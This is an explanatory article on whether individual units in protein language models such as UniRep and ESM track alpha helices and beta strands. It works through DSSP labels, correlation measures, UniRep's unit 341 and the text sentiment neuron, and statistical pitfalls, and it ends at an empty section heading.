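# Do single neurons in protein language models encode helices and strands? The evidence and how it is tested

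## Helices, strands and what counts as a neuron

A protein language model is a neural network trained to predict hidden or next amino acids in protein sequences. Most learn from sequences alone, with no information about how the proteins fold. But since 2019, researchers have reported single units inside these models whose activity varies with the protein's folded shape, in particular with two shapes called alpha helices and beta strands. Judging those reports requires a little structural biology and some care about the word "neuron", which different papers use for different things.

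### Residues, helices and strands

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard types. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. Residues share the same backbone atoms and differ in the side chain attached to the backbone. Nearly every residue has an N–H group and a C=O group in its backbone, and these groups attract one another through hydrogen bonds.

Secondary structure is the local shape of a protein's backbone. In an alpha helix, the chain winds into a right-handed spiral with 3.6 residues per turn, and each N–H group forms a hydrogen bond with the C=O group four residues earlier. In a beta sheet, stretched-out segments called strands lie side by side with hydrogen bonds between them, so bonded residues may be far apart in the sequence. Everything else is called coil.

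*Secondary structure assignment that accurately reflects physical and evolutionary characteristics* gives a physical reason why helices and strands recur. The polar backbone has to pass through the protein's core, where unpaired hydrogen-bonding groups greatly raise the protein's energy, and the chain's geometry allows only two repeating ways to pair them without atoms colliding. The same paper also describes secondary structure as partly "a human construction". Helices are real, but where one starts and stops depends on the definition used.

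The usual definition is a program, DSSP, which Wolfgang Kabsch and Chris Sander published in 1983 and which *DSSP 4*, the paper on its current version, describes as the long-standing standard. DSSP needs the three-dimensional coordinates of the atoms. CMBI's *DSSP 3*, the manual of an earlier version, is blunt that the program predicts nothing and cannot label a mutated protein whose structure nobody has. It discards any hydrogen atoms in the file and places its own, 1 Å from each backbone nitrogen and pointing away from the C=O bond. For each pairing of a C=O with an N–H it then computes an electrostatic energy from four distances in ångströms:

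E = 27.9 × (1/r(O,N) + 1/r(C,H) − 1/r(O,H) − 1/r(C,N)) kcal/mol

If E is below −0.5, the pair counts as bonded. The pattern of bonds determines the labels. A bond from the C=O of residue *i* to the N–H of residue *i*+4 makes a turn, and two such turns in a row make an alpha helix (H). Spacings of three and five give the rarer 3-10 helix (G) and pi helix (I). Bonds between separate stretches of chain give extended strands (E) or isolated bridges (B). Turns outside helices are labeled T, sharp bends are labeled S, and everything else gets a blank or C. Version 4 adds a ninth label for the left-handed polyproline helix.

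A single hydrogen bond can decide which helix label DSSP assigns. PDB-REDO, the project that now hosts DSSP, shows its output for the first residues of an enzyme from the bacterium *Clostridium perfringens*. Residue 3 bonds to residue 6 at −1.2 kcal/mol, and residue 4 bonds to residue 7 at −2.0. These are two consecutive three-residue turns, so residues 4 to 6 get the label G. Residue 4 bonds more strongly to residue 8, at −2.9, which makes an alpha-type turn. A bond between residues 3 and 7 could have completed an alpha helix, but its energy is −0.2, which misses the cutoff.

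Many studies then merge the letters into three classes. *Post-processing enhances protein secondary structure prediction with second order deep learning* uses the common scheme, in which H, G and I become helix, E and B become strand, and the rest becomes coil. Under that scheme, residues 4 to 6 of the enzyme are labelled "helix", although they are not in an alpha helix. A unit that detected alpha helices perfectly and responded to nothing else would therefore be counted wrong on these three residues.

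### How sequences can carry structure

Amino acids differ in how often they occur in each of the three classes. Alanine, leucine and glutamate are more common in helices than their overall frequency would suggest, valine and isoleucine are more common in strands, and glycine and proline tend to break helices. This tendency is called an amino acid's propensity. It predicts the class of a single residue poorly, but a run of residues gives more information. A helix makes a turn every 3.6 residues, so a helix on the protein's surface with one side facing inward tends to have a water-avoiding residue every three or four positions. A strand in the same position tends to have one at every second residue.

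Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021) argue in *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning to 250 million protein sequences* that protein structure leaves a statistical record in sequences, even though sequence databases don't list it. Evolution keeps mutations that are compatible with a working protein, and whether a protein works depends on its structure. Suppose a network is trained to predict a hidden residue. If it can infer that the residue is in the middle of a helix, on the buried side, it can put more probability on leucine and less on proline, and training reinforces this.

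The training objective is simple. For each sequence *x* the researchers pick a random set *M* of positions, replace those residues with a mask symbol, and adjust the network to minimise

loss = − Σ log p(xᵢ | the unmasked residues), summed over the positions i in M

Rives and colleagues convert the loss into an effective number of options per position, so random guessing over their 25 symbols scores 25. The best model that looked only at short runs of residues, with a context of four, scored 17.18, and their best transformer scored 8.46. Wider context therefore helps a great deal, but we can't tell from these numbers what kind of context helps. Recognising a protein's family would also help a model fill in missing residues, and that need not involve helices.

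More direct evidence comes from the same paper, which shows that a linear projection (a weighted sum of a vector's entries) can recover secondary structure from the network's internal vectors. This is strong evidence that the information is somewhere in the network. But the sum combines hundreds or thousands of entries, so the result doesn't show whether any one of them tracks helices by itself.

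### The models

UniRep is the oldest of these models. *Unified rational protein engineering with sequence-only deep representation learning* (Alley, Khimulya and colleagues, 2019) describes how it was trained on about 24 million sequences to predict the next amino acid. It is a recurrent network that processes the protein one residue at a time and updates a running summary, the hidden state, which has 1,900 entries.

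DSSP labels a residue as helical partly based on its bonds to later residues, as with residue 4 of the enzyme above. UniRep processes the sequence from start to end, so its hidden state at residue 4 contains no information from residue 5 onward. At the start of a helix, a hidden unit can therefore only reflect a prediction from the preceding sequence, which probably lowers its agreement with DSSP's labels even if it tracks helices well further in.

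The other three models, ESM-2, ESM-3 and ESM-C (ESM Cambrian), are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each residue and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. These models learn by filling in masked residues, so the vector for a residue can draw on the residues before and after it.

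ESM-2, from Meta's AI research group, is a single-sequence model, according to Meta's description of the code (reproduced by Ecosyste.ms). It takes one protein as input rather than an alignment of the protein's evolutionary relatives. ESM-C is a later replacement, with versions of 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. *ESM Cambrian*, from Biohub, the research organisation that now publishes the ESM models, reports that the 600-million-parameter version rivals an ESM-2 model five times its size, and that its training data included no information on protein structure or function.

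*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) compares ESM-3, which was trained on sequences, structures and functional annotations, with ESM-C, which was trained on sequences only. The experiments give ESM-3 only sequences as input, but a helix neuron in ESM-3 may still have formed because of the structural data used in training. It would therefore be weak evidence that a network can learn helices from sequences alone, which is the more surprising claim. ESM-C or UniRep is a better test of that claim.

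### Three things called a neuron

In UniRep, "neuron" means a recurrent hidden unit, one of the 1,900 entries of the hidden state. *Identify Bitter Peptides by Using Deep Representation Learning Features*, which uses UniRep to classify peptides, writes out the equations. The last of them is

hₜ = oₜ ⊗ tanh(Cₜ)

where *t* is the position in the chain, *C* is the network's memory, *o* is a gate between 0 and 1, and ⊗ multiplies entry by entry. A unit's value thus lies between −1 and 1 at each residue, and a protein of length L yields a table of 1,900 by L numbers. The memory at each position is a gated copy of the previous memory plus a gated new input, so a unit can hold roughly the same value over a run of residues. That would suit a feature like a helix, which usually lasts for several.

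Two things in a transformer could count as a neuron. One is a coordinate, or single entry, of the residual stream, the vector that the transformer passes from layer to layer at each residue. The 600-million-parameter ESM-C has 36 layers, and its residual-stream vector has 1,152 entries.

The other candidate is the MLP neuron, which lives inside the feed-forward step (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron). Pomerants and colleagues define it as a single scalar dimension of the vector that comes after the activation function. If *x* is the normalised residual-stream vector at a residue, the layer's output is

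MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here aᵢ(x) is a number, the activation of neuron *i* at this residue, and vᵢ is that neuron's output vector, which training fixes and which is the same for every residue of every protein. The layer adds the whole sum to the residual stream. In ESM-C, which uses an activation called SwiGLU, the activation is a product of two terms:

aᵢ(x) = SiLU(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

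The vectors gᵢ and uᵢ are also learned. The sum is exact for ESM-C because it has no bias terms. A network with biases adds one constant vector to the sum.

In the formula, an MLP neuron has an input pattern that drives it and a fixed effect on what follows. A residual-stream coordinate has neither, and its value is a total that includes contributions from every earlier attention step and every earlier MLP neuron whose vᵢ has a nonzero entry at that place. There is also a mathematical reason to expect coordinates to have less clear meanings. Leaving aside details of normalisation, one could rotate the residual stream, rotate the weights to match, and get a network with identical predictions and completely different coordinates. This doesn't work for MLP neurons, because the activation function acts on each of them separately, or for UniRep's units, because the gates and the tanh work entry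 by entry. Even so, an MLP neuron or a hidden unit may not have one clean meaning, since a network may store more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions.

The number of units also differs. Pomerants and colleagues identify 3,510 important MLP neurons in ESM-C, which they say are 3.17 per cent of the total, implying about 110,000 in the whole model. Someone who searches all of these for the best match to "helix" is far more likely to find a good match by chance than someone who searches 1,900 units. But residual-stream vectors are easier to get. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the code page for ESM-C, shows how to get them for every layer with a single option, while MLP activations take extra code. A paper on "neurons" may have measured either, so it is worth checking which.

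### Measuring the match between a unit and a label

In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 residues are in helices. A unit that is either on (1) or off (0) is on at 300 residues, 240 of them in helices. The usual measures for this unit are as follows.

| Measure | Definition | Value for this unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (r) | (mean activation in helices − mean activation elsewhere) ÷ standard deviation of the activation × √(p(1−p)), where p is the share of residues in helices | (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ 0.458 × 0.490 = 0.53 |
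| Precision | share of "on" residues that are in helices | 240 ÷ 300 = 0.80 |
| Recall | share of helix residues at which the unit is on | 240 ÷ 400 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.96 ÷ 1.40 = 0.69 |
| AUROC | chance that a random helix residue has a higher activation than a random other residue, with ties counting half | 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75 |

Activations are graded, so precision, recall and F1 require a threshold for counting a unit as "on". Tuning that threshold on the same proteins used for scoring inflates the score. Pearson correlation and AUROC don't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. A unit whose activation falls in helices has a negative correlation and an AUROC below 0.5, and it can be just as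 informative as one whose activation rises.

F1 is the easiest of these measures to misread. If 40% of residues are helical, a unit that is active at every residue has a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is then 0.57, even though its activity carries no information about which residues are helical. Its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. An F1 score for helices therefore means little unless the share of helical residues is also known.

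### Four claims of rising strength

"This neuron encodes helices" can mean at least four things, and each asks for more evidence than the one before.

1. The unit correlates with helices. Its average activation differs between helix residues and the rest. UniRep's helix-strand unit, with a correlation of 0.33 with helix labels, meets this standard.
2. The unit responds selectively to helices. It is active in helices and not in response to other things that merely tend to accompany them. A unit that fired at every alanine would correlate with helices, because alanine is common there, and would fail this test.
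3. Helices can be read from the unit alone. Given its activation and nothing else, one can tell which residues of a new protein are helical, about as well as with the whole network. A unit that fired only at the first residue of each helix could be perfectly selective and would still miss most helical residues.
4. The model uses the unit when it predicts. If a researcher changes the activation, the predicted amino acids change in the way that a change of mind about the helix would produce, for instance with more probability on proline.

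The first three claims concern what an observer can learn from the unit, so recorded activity can provide evidence for or against them. The fourth concerns cause and effect inside the network, and establishing it requires an intervention. The fourth also does not depend on the third. A network could use a weakly correlated unit as one of fifty that jointly carry the helix signal, and it could also contain a unit whose activity makes helices easy to identify but has no effect on any prediction.

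## Single units reported to track structure

### Unit 341 in UniRep

The best-known case is described in a few sentences of the UniRep preprint of March 2019. Alley and colleagues ran 3,720 single-domain proteins through UniRep and recorded the hidden state at each residue. The proteins came from SCOP, a database that sorts proteins by how they fold. They then correlated the hidden units with each residue's secondary structure label, taken from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of protein structures. Unit 341 correlated with alpha helices at 0.33 and with beta strands at −0.35. In their methods, they call it a "strong" detector of both, which overstates the result because the unit accounts for only about 11% of the variance in the helix labels.

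Together, the two correlations indicate that the unit's average activation in coil lies between its averages in strands and helices. A unit that rose in helices but did not distinguish strands from coil would still correlate negatively with strands, because a strand residue is never a helix residue, but that correlation could be no stronger than −0.33. Unit 341 reaches −0.35, so its average activation must be lower in strands than in coil. By similar reasoning, it must be higher in helices than in coil, unless the proteins contain almost no coil. The unit therefore behaves like a rough scale with strands at the bottom and helices at the top, which makes "helix-strand unit" a better name for it than "helix neuron".

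The preprint also gives p-values, below 0.00001 for helices and below 0.000002 for strands. These thresholds are oddly high. With correlations of this size, about 170 independent observations would be enough to reach both, and the p-values should be far smaller even if each of the 3,720 proteins counted as a single observation. Alley and colleagues may have calculated them on a small subset or meant them only as loose bounds. Either way, the p-values only bear on whether the true correlations could be zero, which is not a serious concern here. Results for the other 1,899 units would be more useful. The preprint gives helix and strand correlations only for unit 341, so it is unclear whether this unit stands out or narrowly beats many similar ones.

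Alley and colleagues then looked at how the activation of unit 341 changes along a helix or strand. They extracted every continuous helix and strand, about 14,000 helices and 20,000 strands, and included flanking residues on each side equal to 30% of its length. They aligned these segments on a common scale and averaged the unit's activation at each relative position. From the resulting curves, they inferred that the unit encodes features of whole helices and strands, "going beyond individual amino acids".

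The inference would be stronger if the curves had been compared with those that amino acid propensities alone would produce. Averaging also hides how reliable the unit is, since a smooth curve over 14,000 helices could come from a unit that responds weakly to most of them and not at all to many others.

The remaining evidence is two pictures. In the first, the researchers colored the structure of the Lac repressor, a bacterial protein that switches off the genes for digesting lactose, by the activation of unit 341, and judged by eye that the colors fit the statistics. The second shows HHH_0142, a small artificial protein with three helices. Designed proteins like this one made up only about one in ten million of UniRep's training sequences, so familiarity with the protein's family probably can't explain the match. But a three-helix protein is an easy case because most of its residues are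 helical, so a unit that stayed high throughout would mismatch the structure only in the loops and at the ends.

This evidence establishes the weakest of the four claims, that the unit correlates with helices. Alley and colleagues also argue that the unit is selective, but they did not run the control that would test this. They did not try to identify helices in new proteins from unit 341 alone, or alter its activation to see whether UniRep's predictions changed.

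### The solvent-accessibility model

Alley and colleagues thought UniRep's representation was likely "entangled", with several neurons possibly encoding the same feature, and nothing in the training encouraged the hidden units to encode different features. For a second property, they therefore looked for a combination of units.

The property was solvent accessibility, which measures how much of a residue's surface water can reach. Buried residues score low and exposed ones score high. The researchers sampled 1,500 proteins from the PDB and ran DSSP on the structures, since DSSP calculates accessibility as well as secondary structure. They kept a protein only if the program finished without an error and its residue numbering matched the sequence. Just 448 of the 1,500 passed. Structures with missing residues would tend to fail the second condition, so the surviving set probably leans towards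 complete, well-ordered proteins. (The helix and strand correlations don't depend on this set.)

They then fitted a LASSO model, a linear regression with a penalty on the size of its weights. If yᵢ is the accessibility of residue *i* and hᵢⱼ is the activation of unit *j* at that residue, the model picks the weights w and the constant b that minimize

mean of (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼ hᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The second term drives many weights to exactly zero, so the model uses only some of the 1,900 units. A larger λ leaves fewer units in the model. The researchers chose λ by ten-fold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model on nine tenths of the data and scoring it on the rest.

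The preprint presents the result as a colored picture of bovine rhodopsin, a light-sensing protein from the eyes of cows. The supplement to *Unified rational protein engineering with sequence-based deep representation learning*, the version Alley, Khimulya and colleagues published in *Nature Methods*, adds a correlation of 0.38 between the model's output and accessibility. This figure comes from the 348 residues of rhodopsin alone and is not an average over the 448 structures. It could be inflated if rhodopsin was among the proteins used for fitting.

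The preprint's main text introduces this result as one of several "other neuron correlations", but the figure shows a weighted sum of neurons. The result is evidence that UniRep's hidden state carries some information about burial, but it doesn't show whether any single unit does. Unit 341 is therefore the only single unit for which the preprint reports a structural correlation.

### The sentiment neuron

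Alley and colleagues chose UniRep's architecture partly because of its success with text, where one model had become known for a single unit that tracked sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They used its units to classify reviews as positive or negative, with the same kind of penalty as LASSO, and noticed that the classifier relied on very few units, and mostly on one. On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), described the unit as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal".

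This is much stronger evidence than any published for unit 341. IMDB's test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so an accuracy of 92.30% implies a correlation of about 0.85 between the thresholded unit and the labels. The third claim, that one can read the property from the unit alone, requires comparing the unit with the whole network on the same task, and Radford and colleagues did this.

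They also intervened on the unit, holding it at 1 or at −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1. The control was imperfect, since one of the samples they show for −1 opens with "Great little item." Still, this is direct evidence for the fourth claim, that the network uses the unit when it predicts. There is less evidence on selectivity, but OpenAI gives a suggestive example. In a sentence complaining that nearly everything "got lost in the film", the unit moved in the negative direction after "lost" and then moved further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. A unit that reacted only to individual words wouldn't do that. The protein equivalent would be to keep one residue fixed, change its surroundings so that it moves from a helix to a strand, and check whether unit 341's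 value changes accordingly.

Later work cut back the claim that the unit holds almost all of the signal. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the original network's weights and trained classifiers on all of its units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB |
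|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and slightly raises it on the Stanford data, so the other units also carry nearly all the sentiment information. The unit alone is almost as accurate as the full network on IMDB, the dataset used for the original claim, but about three points less accurate on the other three datasets. Donnelly and Roegiest also used the Stanford data to train a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 units. Most of these classifiers were more accurate than the sentiment unit.

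Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input and left the language model unchanged. Their result shows that a classifier can predict sentiment without the unit, but leaves open whether the language model needs it. The result therefore doesn't count against the intervention by Radford and colleagues, which concerned the text the network generates. It does undermine the inference that the unit must be where the network stores sentiment because it predicts sentiment well.

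When they retrained the text model from scratch, a strongly predictive sentiment unit appeared again, with its sign reversed. This makes a coincidence in one training run less likely, and the same check would be useful for unit 341. They also found that the state of this kind of network can depend heavily on its most recent input. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test review, the accuracy of the classifier using all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word made little difference, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. If UniRep behaves similarly, unit 341 may mostly reflect the last several residues. It would then go "beyond individual amino acids" mainly by responding to short runs of them.

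No results like those in the table above exist for unit 341. Determining whether it holds most or only a small part of UniRep's information about helices would require comparing helix predictions from all 1,900 units, from all except unit 341, and from unit 341 alone.

### An outlier coordinate in ESM-2

A more recent case concerns disorder rather than helices or strands. In the doctoral thesis *Protein Language Models* (University of Trieste), Villegas García (2025) reports a single coordinate in the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 that tracks intrinsically disordered regions, which are stretches of protein with no well-defined structure.

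Coordinate 1542 of the residual stream first attracted attention because its average value is several orders of magnitude larger than those of most coordinates, which are close to zero. It keeps the same index in every layer, as expected of a residual-stream coordinate. Text models also have such "outlier dimensions", and deleting one harms a text model far more than deleting an ordinary coordinate does. So even if residual-stream coordinates are interchangeable in principle, one can play a very different role from the rest in a trained network.

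To test the link with disorder, Villegas García took 3,513 proteins from MobiDB, a database of disorder annotations, and kept to its "Gold" level of evidence, which consists of manually curated annotations and their extension to related proteins. Each residue had a label of 1 if it was in a disordered region and 0 if not. Villegas García first trained a logistic regression on all the coordinates of a layer, as a baseline, and then trained a separate one on each coordinate by itself. For a single coordinate with value *x*, the model is

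p(disordered) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wx + b)))

where training sets w and b. Coordinate 1542 did better than any other at layer 20 of 36, with an F1 score of about 0.5.

The coordinate's rank as the best of 2,560 is more informative than its F1 of 0.5. If a third of the residues were disordered, a classifier that called every residue disordered would also have an F1 of 0.5. The ranking avoids that problem because all the coordinates were tested against the same labels.

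The coordinate also takes especially high values at the markers that ESM-2 places before the first residue and after the last one. Disordered stretches are common at the ends of proteins, so a coordinate that was merely higher near the ends would pick up some of them. Amino acid composition could also contribute, because disordered regions tend to be rich in charged and polar residues. Villegas García suggests that disordered regions may play a role in protein models like that of punctuation in text models, where common tokens such as full stops can serve as anchors. So far, the only evidence for this is the analogy with text models.

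Of the four claims, the thesis establishes the correlation and tests whether disorder can be read from the coordinate alone, with moderate success. It does not test selectivity against position or composition, and it reports no experiment that deleted coordinate 1542. Even a deletion would be hard to interpret, because ESM-2 rescales the whole vector before each attention and feed-forward step, and one huge coordinate strongly affects the scale. Removing it would disturb everything else in the vector, whether or not the network uses it to represent disorder. The thesis doesn't conclude that neurons generally have single meanings. In a separate experiment on a protein domain, it found the relevant information concentrated in a small group of neurons rather than in one.

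### Claims about ESM-2 and ESM-3 neurons

Other recent reports of structural neurons come from attempts to describe many neurons at once. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) gives a written description of every neuron in three ESM-2 models. It prints six randomly chosen labels from a 12-layer model, one of which mentions secondary structure. According to that label, neuron 204 in layer 4 responds most to proteins that are highly charged at neutral pH and contain a sizeable share of beta sheet.

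The label describes whole proteins, so a neuron could fit it perfectly without being more active at a protein's strand residues than at its other residues. The label also combines two properties, charge and strand content. If highly charged proteins in the sample happened to contain many strands, a neuron that responded only to charge would fit it reasonably well. The label is therefore evidence of at most a protein-level correlation, which is weaker than what Alley and colleagues showed for unit 341.

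The comparison of ESM-3 with ESM-C by Pomerants and colleagues is more relevant to what models learn from sequences. They study how the models fill in a masked residue when the surrounding segment occurs twice in the same protein. They alter the sequence by replacing amino acids in the other copy with similar ones. They then rank MLP neurons by estimating how much the probability of the correct residue would change if each neuron took the value it has on the altered sequence. The neurons that matter for this task include some that are sensitive to secondary structure in ESM-3, but not in ESM-C. They connect this difference to training, since ESM-3 learned from structures as well as sequences.

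The comparison can't settle whether training is the cause, because ESM-3 is also larger than ESM-C, with 1.4 billion parameters against 600 million. The analysis also covers only neurons that matter for completing repeats, about 3% of those in ESM-C, so ESM-C may have helix or strand neurons that serve some other purpose. The study partly supports the fourth claim, because it selects neurons by their estimated effect on a prediction. It shows that certain structure-sensitive neurons help ESM-3 complete repeats, but they could do so through some other property they respond to. Showing that the helix or strand signal itself matters would take an experiment that changes that signal without changing the rest of the neuron's input.

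## How strong a correlation of 0.33 is, and how to test it

Unit 341 shares 11% of its variance with the helix labels. Error rates are easier to judge than shared variance, and we can estimate them from the correlation with a few assumptions.

### From a correlation to an error rate

Suppose that 35% of residues are in helices, and that the unit's activation follows a normal distribution with the same spread inside and outside them. The correlation then determines the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations within a group. Statisticians call this gap *d*. An appendix from the Russell Sage Foundation relates it to the correlation as r = d / √(d² + A), where A depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. If *p* is the share of residues in helices, A equals 1 / (p(1−p)), and solving for d gives

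d = r / √(p(1−p)(1−r²)) = 0.33 / √(0.35 × 0.65 × 0.891) ≈ 0.73

The AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to about 0.70, compared with 0.5 for a unit that does no better than chance. *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies* (Rice and Harris, 2005) has a table of equivalent values of r, d and AUROC for comparing studies that report different measures.

Now use the unit as a detector that signals "helix" whenever the activation exceeds a threshold. Out of 1,000 residues, 350 of them helical, it would do roughly this well:

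| Rule | Helix residues found (of 350) | False alarms (of 650) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never signal "helix" | 0 | 0 | 350 |
| Threshold halfway between the two averages | 225 | 232 | 357 |
| Threshold with the fewest errors | 111 | 73 | 312 |

The halfway threshold correctly classifies about 64% of the residues in each group, but it makes slightly more errors than never signaling a helix, and half of its helix signals are false. The best threshold lowers the error rate only from 35% to 31%, and it misses two thirds of the helix residues.

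The estimate depends only slightly on the assumed share of helix residues, since any share between 25% and 45% gives an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.72. The share matters more when comparing correlations from different sets of proteins. McGrath and Meyer point out in *When Effect Sizes Disagree* that r and d differ in how sensitive they are to the base rate of a yes-or-no variable, which can change the conclusions people draw. On a set of mostly-strand proteins with 10% of their residues in helices, a unit with the same d of 0.73 would have a correlation of only 0.21. Its AUROC would still be 0.70, because AUROC is insensitive to base rates, as *The ROC area under the curve (or mean ridit) as an effect-size* notes.

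The assumption of normal distributions is riskier. A unit that switched on at 16% of helix residues and nowhere else would also have a correlation of 0.33, but with perfect precision and an AUROC of only 0.58. The helix correlation alone can't distinguish this rare but reliable signal from a weak tendency across all helices, but for unit 341 the strand correlation can.

### The helix and strand results overlap

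Because helix and strand labels exclude each other, they are negatively correlated before any neural network comes in. If the shares of helix and strand are p and q, the correlation between the labels is

−√( pq / ((1−p)(1−q)) )

If 35% of residues are helix and 25% are strand, the correlation between the two labels is about −0.42. A helix unit that responds equally to strands and coil would therefore correlate with strands at only 0.33 × −0.42, or about −0.14. The rare but reliable unit imagined above would also show −0.14. Unit 341's correlation with strands is much more negative, at −0.35.

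Assuming the same shares of helix, strand and coil, the unit's average activation is 0.45 standard deviations above its overall mean in helices, 0.61 below it in strands and almost exactly at the mean in coil, where the standard deviation is that of the unit's overall activation. The averages for strand, coil and helix are therefore close to evenly spaced, in that order.

The two correlations overlap. Separately, the labels account for 11% and 12% of the variance in the activation, but together they account for only about 16%, less than the sum of 23%. If the spread of activations is the same in all three classes, the unit separates helices from strands with an AUROC of about 0.79, strands from coil with 0.68 and helices from coil with 0.64. Helices mostly border on coil, so the unit is weakest at the comparison needed to find where a helix starts and ends.

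By a rough estimate from the same figures, sorting residues into helix, strand and coil by this unit's activation alone would be right about 48% of the time, compared with 40% for calling every residue coil. Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE*, a set of benchmarks for protein models, got 73% from UniRep's full representation. The two results aren't directly comparable, because they trained a further network on labeled structures to make the predictions, and the plain amino acid sequence already gave 69% in the same setup. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that unit 341 holds most of what UniRep has learned about secondary structure.

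### Why a small p-value says little

The p-value for a correlation is the probability of finding one at least as strong if the two quantities were unrelated. With enough data, the p-value is tiny even for correlations too weak to be useful. In a sample of 100,000 independent residues, a correlation of 0.007 would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

Residues aren't independent, however. A residue next to a helix residue is usually in the helix too, and UniRep's hidden units can hold a value over several positions. A series whose neighboring values resemble each other is called autocorrelated, and two autocorrelated series contain fewer independent comparisons than their length suggests. A standard correction replaces the number of residues *n* with an effective number:

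n_eff = n / (1 + 2 Σ ρ₁(k) ρ₂(k))

Here ρ₁(k) is the correlation between the activation at one residue and the activation *k* residues later, ρ₂(k) is the same correlation for the labels, and the sum runs over all distances *k*. If both correlations are multiplied by 0.8 with each step along the chain, 1,000 residues are equivalent to about 220 independent ones.

*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) shows how badly this can mislead. Meijer correlated the firing rates of 40,010 neurons, recorded in 58 mice, with the price of Bitcoin at the time. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons. After a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests, 34.7% were still significant. When Meijer replaced the price with a series of random numbers, only 4.9% were significant, about what the threshold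 allows by chance. The misleading correlations came from slow trends in the price, and filtering out those trends removed much of the effect.

Helices and strands are shorter than those trends, but short runs are enough to cause false positives. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated pairs of unrelated yes-or-no series of 300 steps. At each step, a series had a one-in-ten chance of jumping to a random state, so it formed runs, as helix labels do. A standard test that treats the steps as independent gave false positives for most pairs.

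The correlation of unit 341 is probably not an accident of this kind. Accidental correlations are negative as often as they are positive, so they tend to cancel when one pools many unrelated proteins. Even if each of the 3,720 proteins in the UniRep analysis counted as a single observation, the standard error would be only about 0.016.

Alley and colleagues also had 1,900 units to choose from. If all 1,900 were unrelated to helices and strands, the strongest correlation among them would typically be about 0.06, or 3.6 standard errors from zero. Some of the proteins are related, however, and partly repeat the same evidence. If the set were equivalent to only 500 independent proteins, the strongest chance correlation would be about 0.16. It would reach 0.33 only if the set were equivalent to about 120.

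So the association is almost certainly real. It is still unclear how strong it would be on new proteins, and whether it reflects anything beyond the many ordinary ways in which sequence and structure are related.

### Choosing the unit on some families and scoring it on others

Picking the best of many units and reporting its score on the same data tends to overstate the score, because the unit was picked partly for noise that happened to raise it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, and found at least one case in 42% of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008.

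Their demonstration used scans of people who were judging pictures in one of two ways. The researchers selected responsive spots in the brain using all of the data, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified which judgment a person was making with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well on random numbers. When they selected the spots without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance on both the random numbers and the judgments. The classifier could also tell what kind of object was in the picture, and it still did so with about 75% accuracy after this change.

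The distortion for unit 341 is probably far smaller, because the sample is large and the selection involves one unit rather than a weighted pattern. In any case, it is easy to avoid by choosing the unit, its sign and any threshold on one set of proteins, and then scoring that unit once on another.

A random split of the proteins isn't enough, because it can put close relatives in both sets. Relatives have similar sequences and helices in much the same places, so a protein in the second set with a relative in the first is hardly a new test. For their secondary structure benchmark, Rao and colleagues allowed no protein in the test set to match one in the training set at more than 25% of aligned residues. In a separate test, they trained five models to predict amino acids and kept whole protein families out of training. All five did worse on those families than on new proteins from families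 they were trained on, and the accuracy of the best model fell from 45% to 30%.

Limiting sequence identity between the training and test sets does not fully separate them, since proteins with very different sequences can share a fold. The proteins used for unit 341 came from SCOP, which groups proteins into families, superfamilies and folds, so one could keep each superfamily entirely in one set. Elsewhere in the same preprint, Alley and colleagues set aside test data for their predictions of protein stability and did not look at it until their models were final, but they describe no split for unit 341.

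Relatedness also affects the margin of error. The 3,720 proteins probably contain around 600,000 residues, and treating those as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 ± 0.002. With one observation per protein, the margin is about ± 0.03, and with 500 independent groups it is about ± 0.08. A bootstrap over families gives an interval without having to guess the number of independent observations. One can draw whole families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, recompute the correlation, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. It allows for both autocorrelation and shared ancestry because all the residues of related proteins stay together.

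### Building a null distribution

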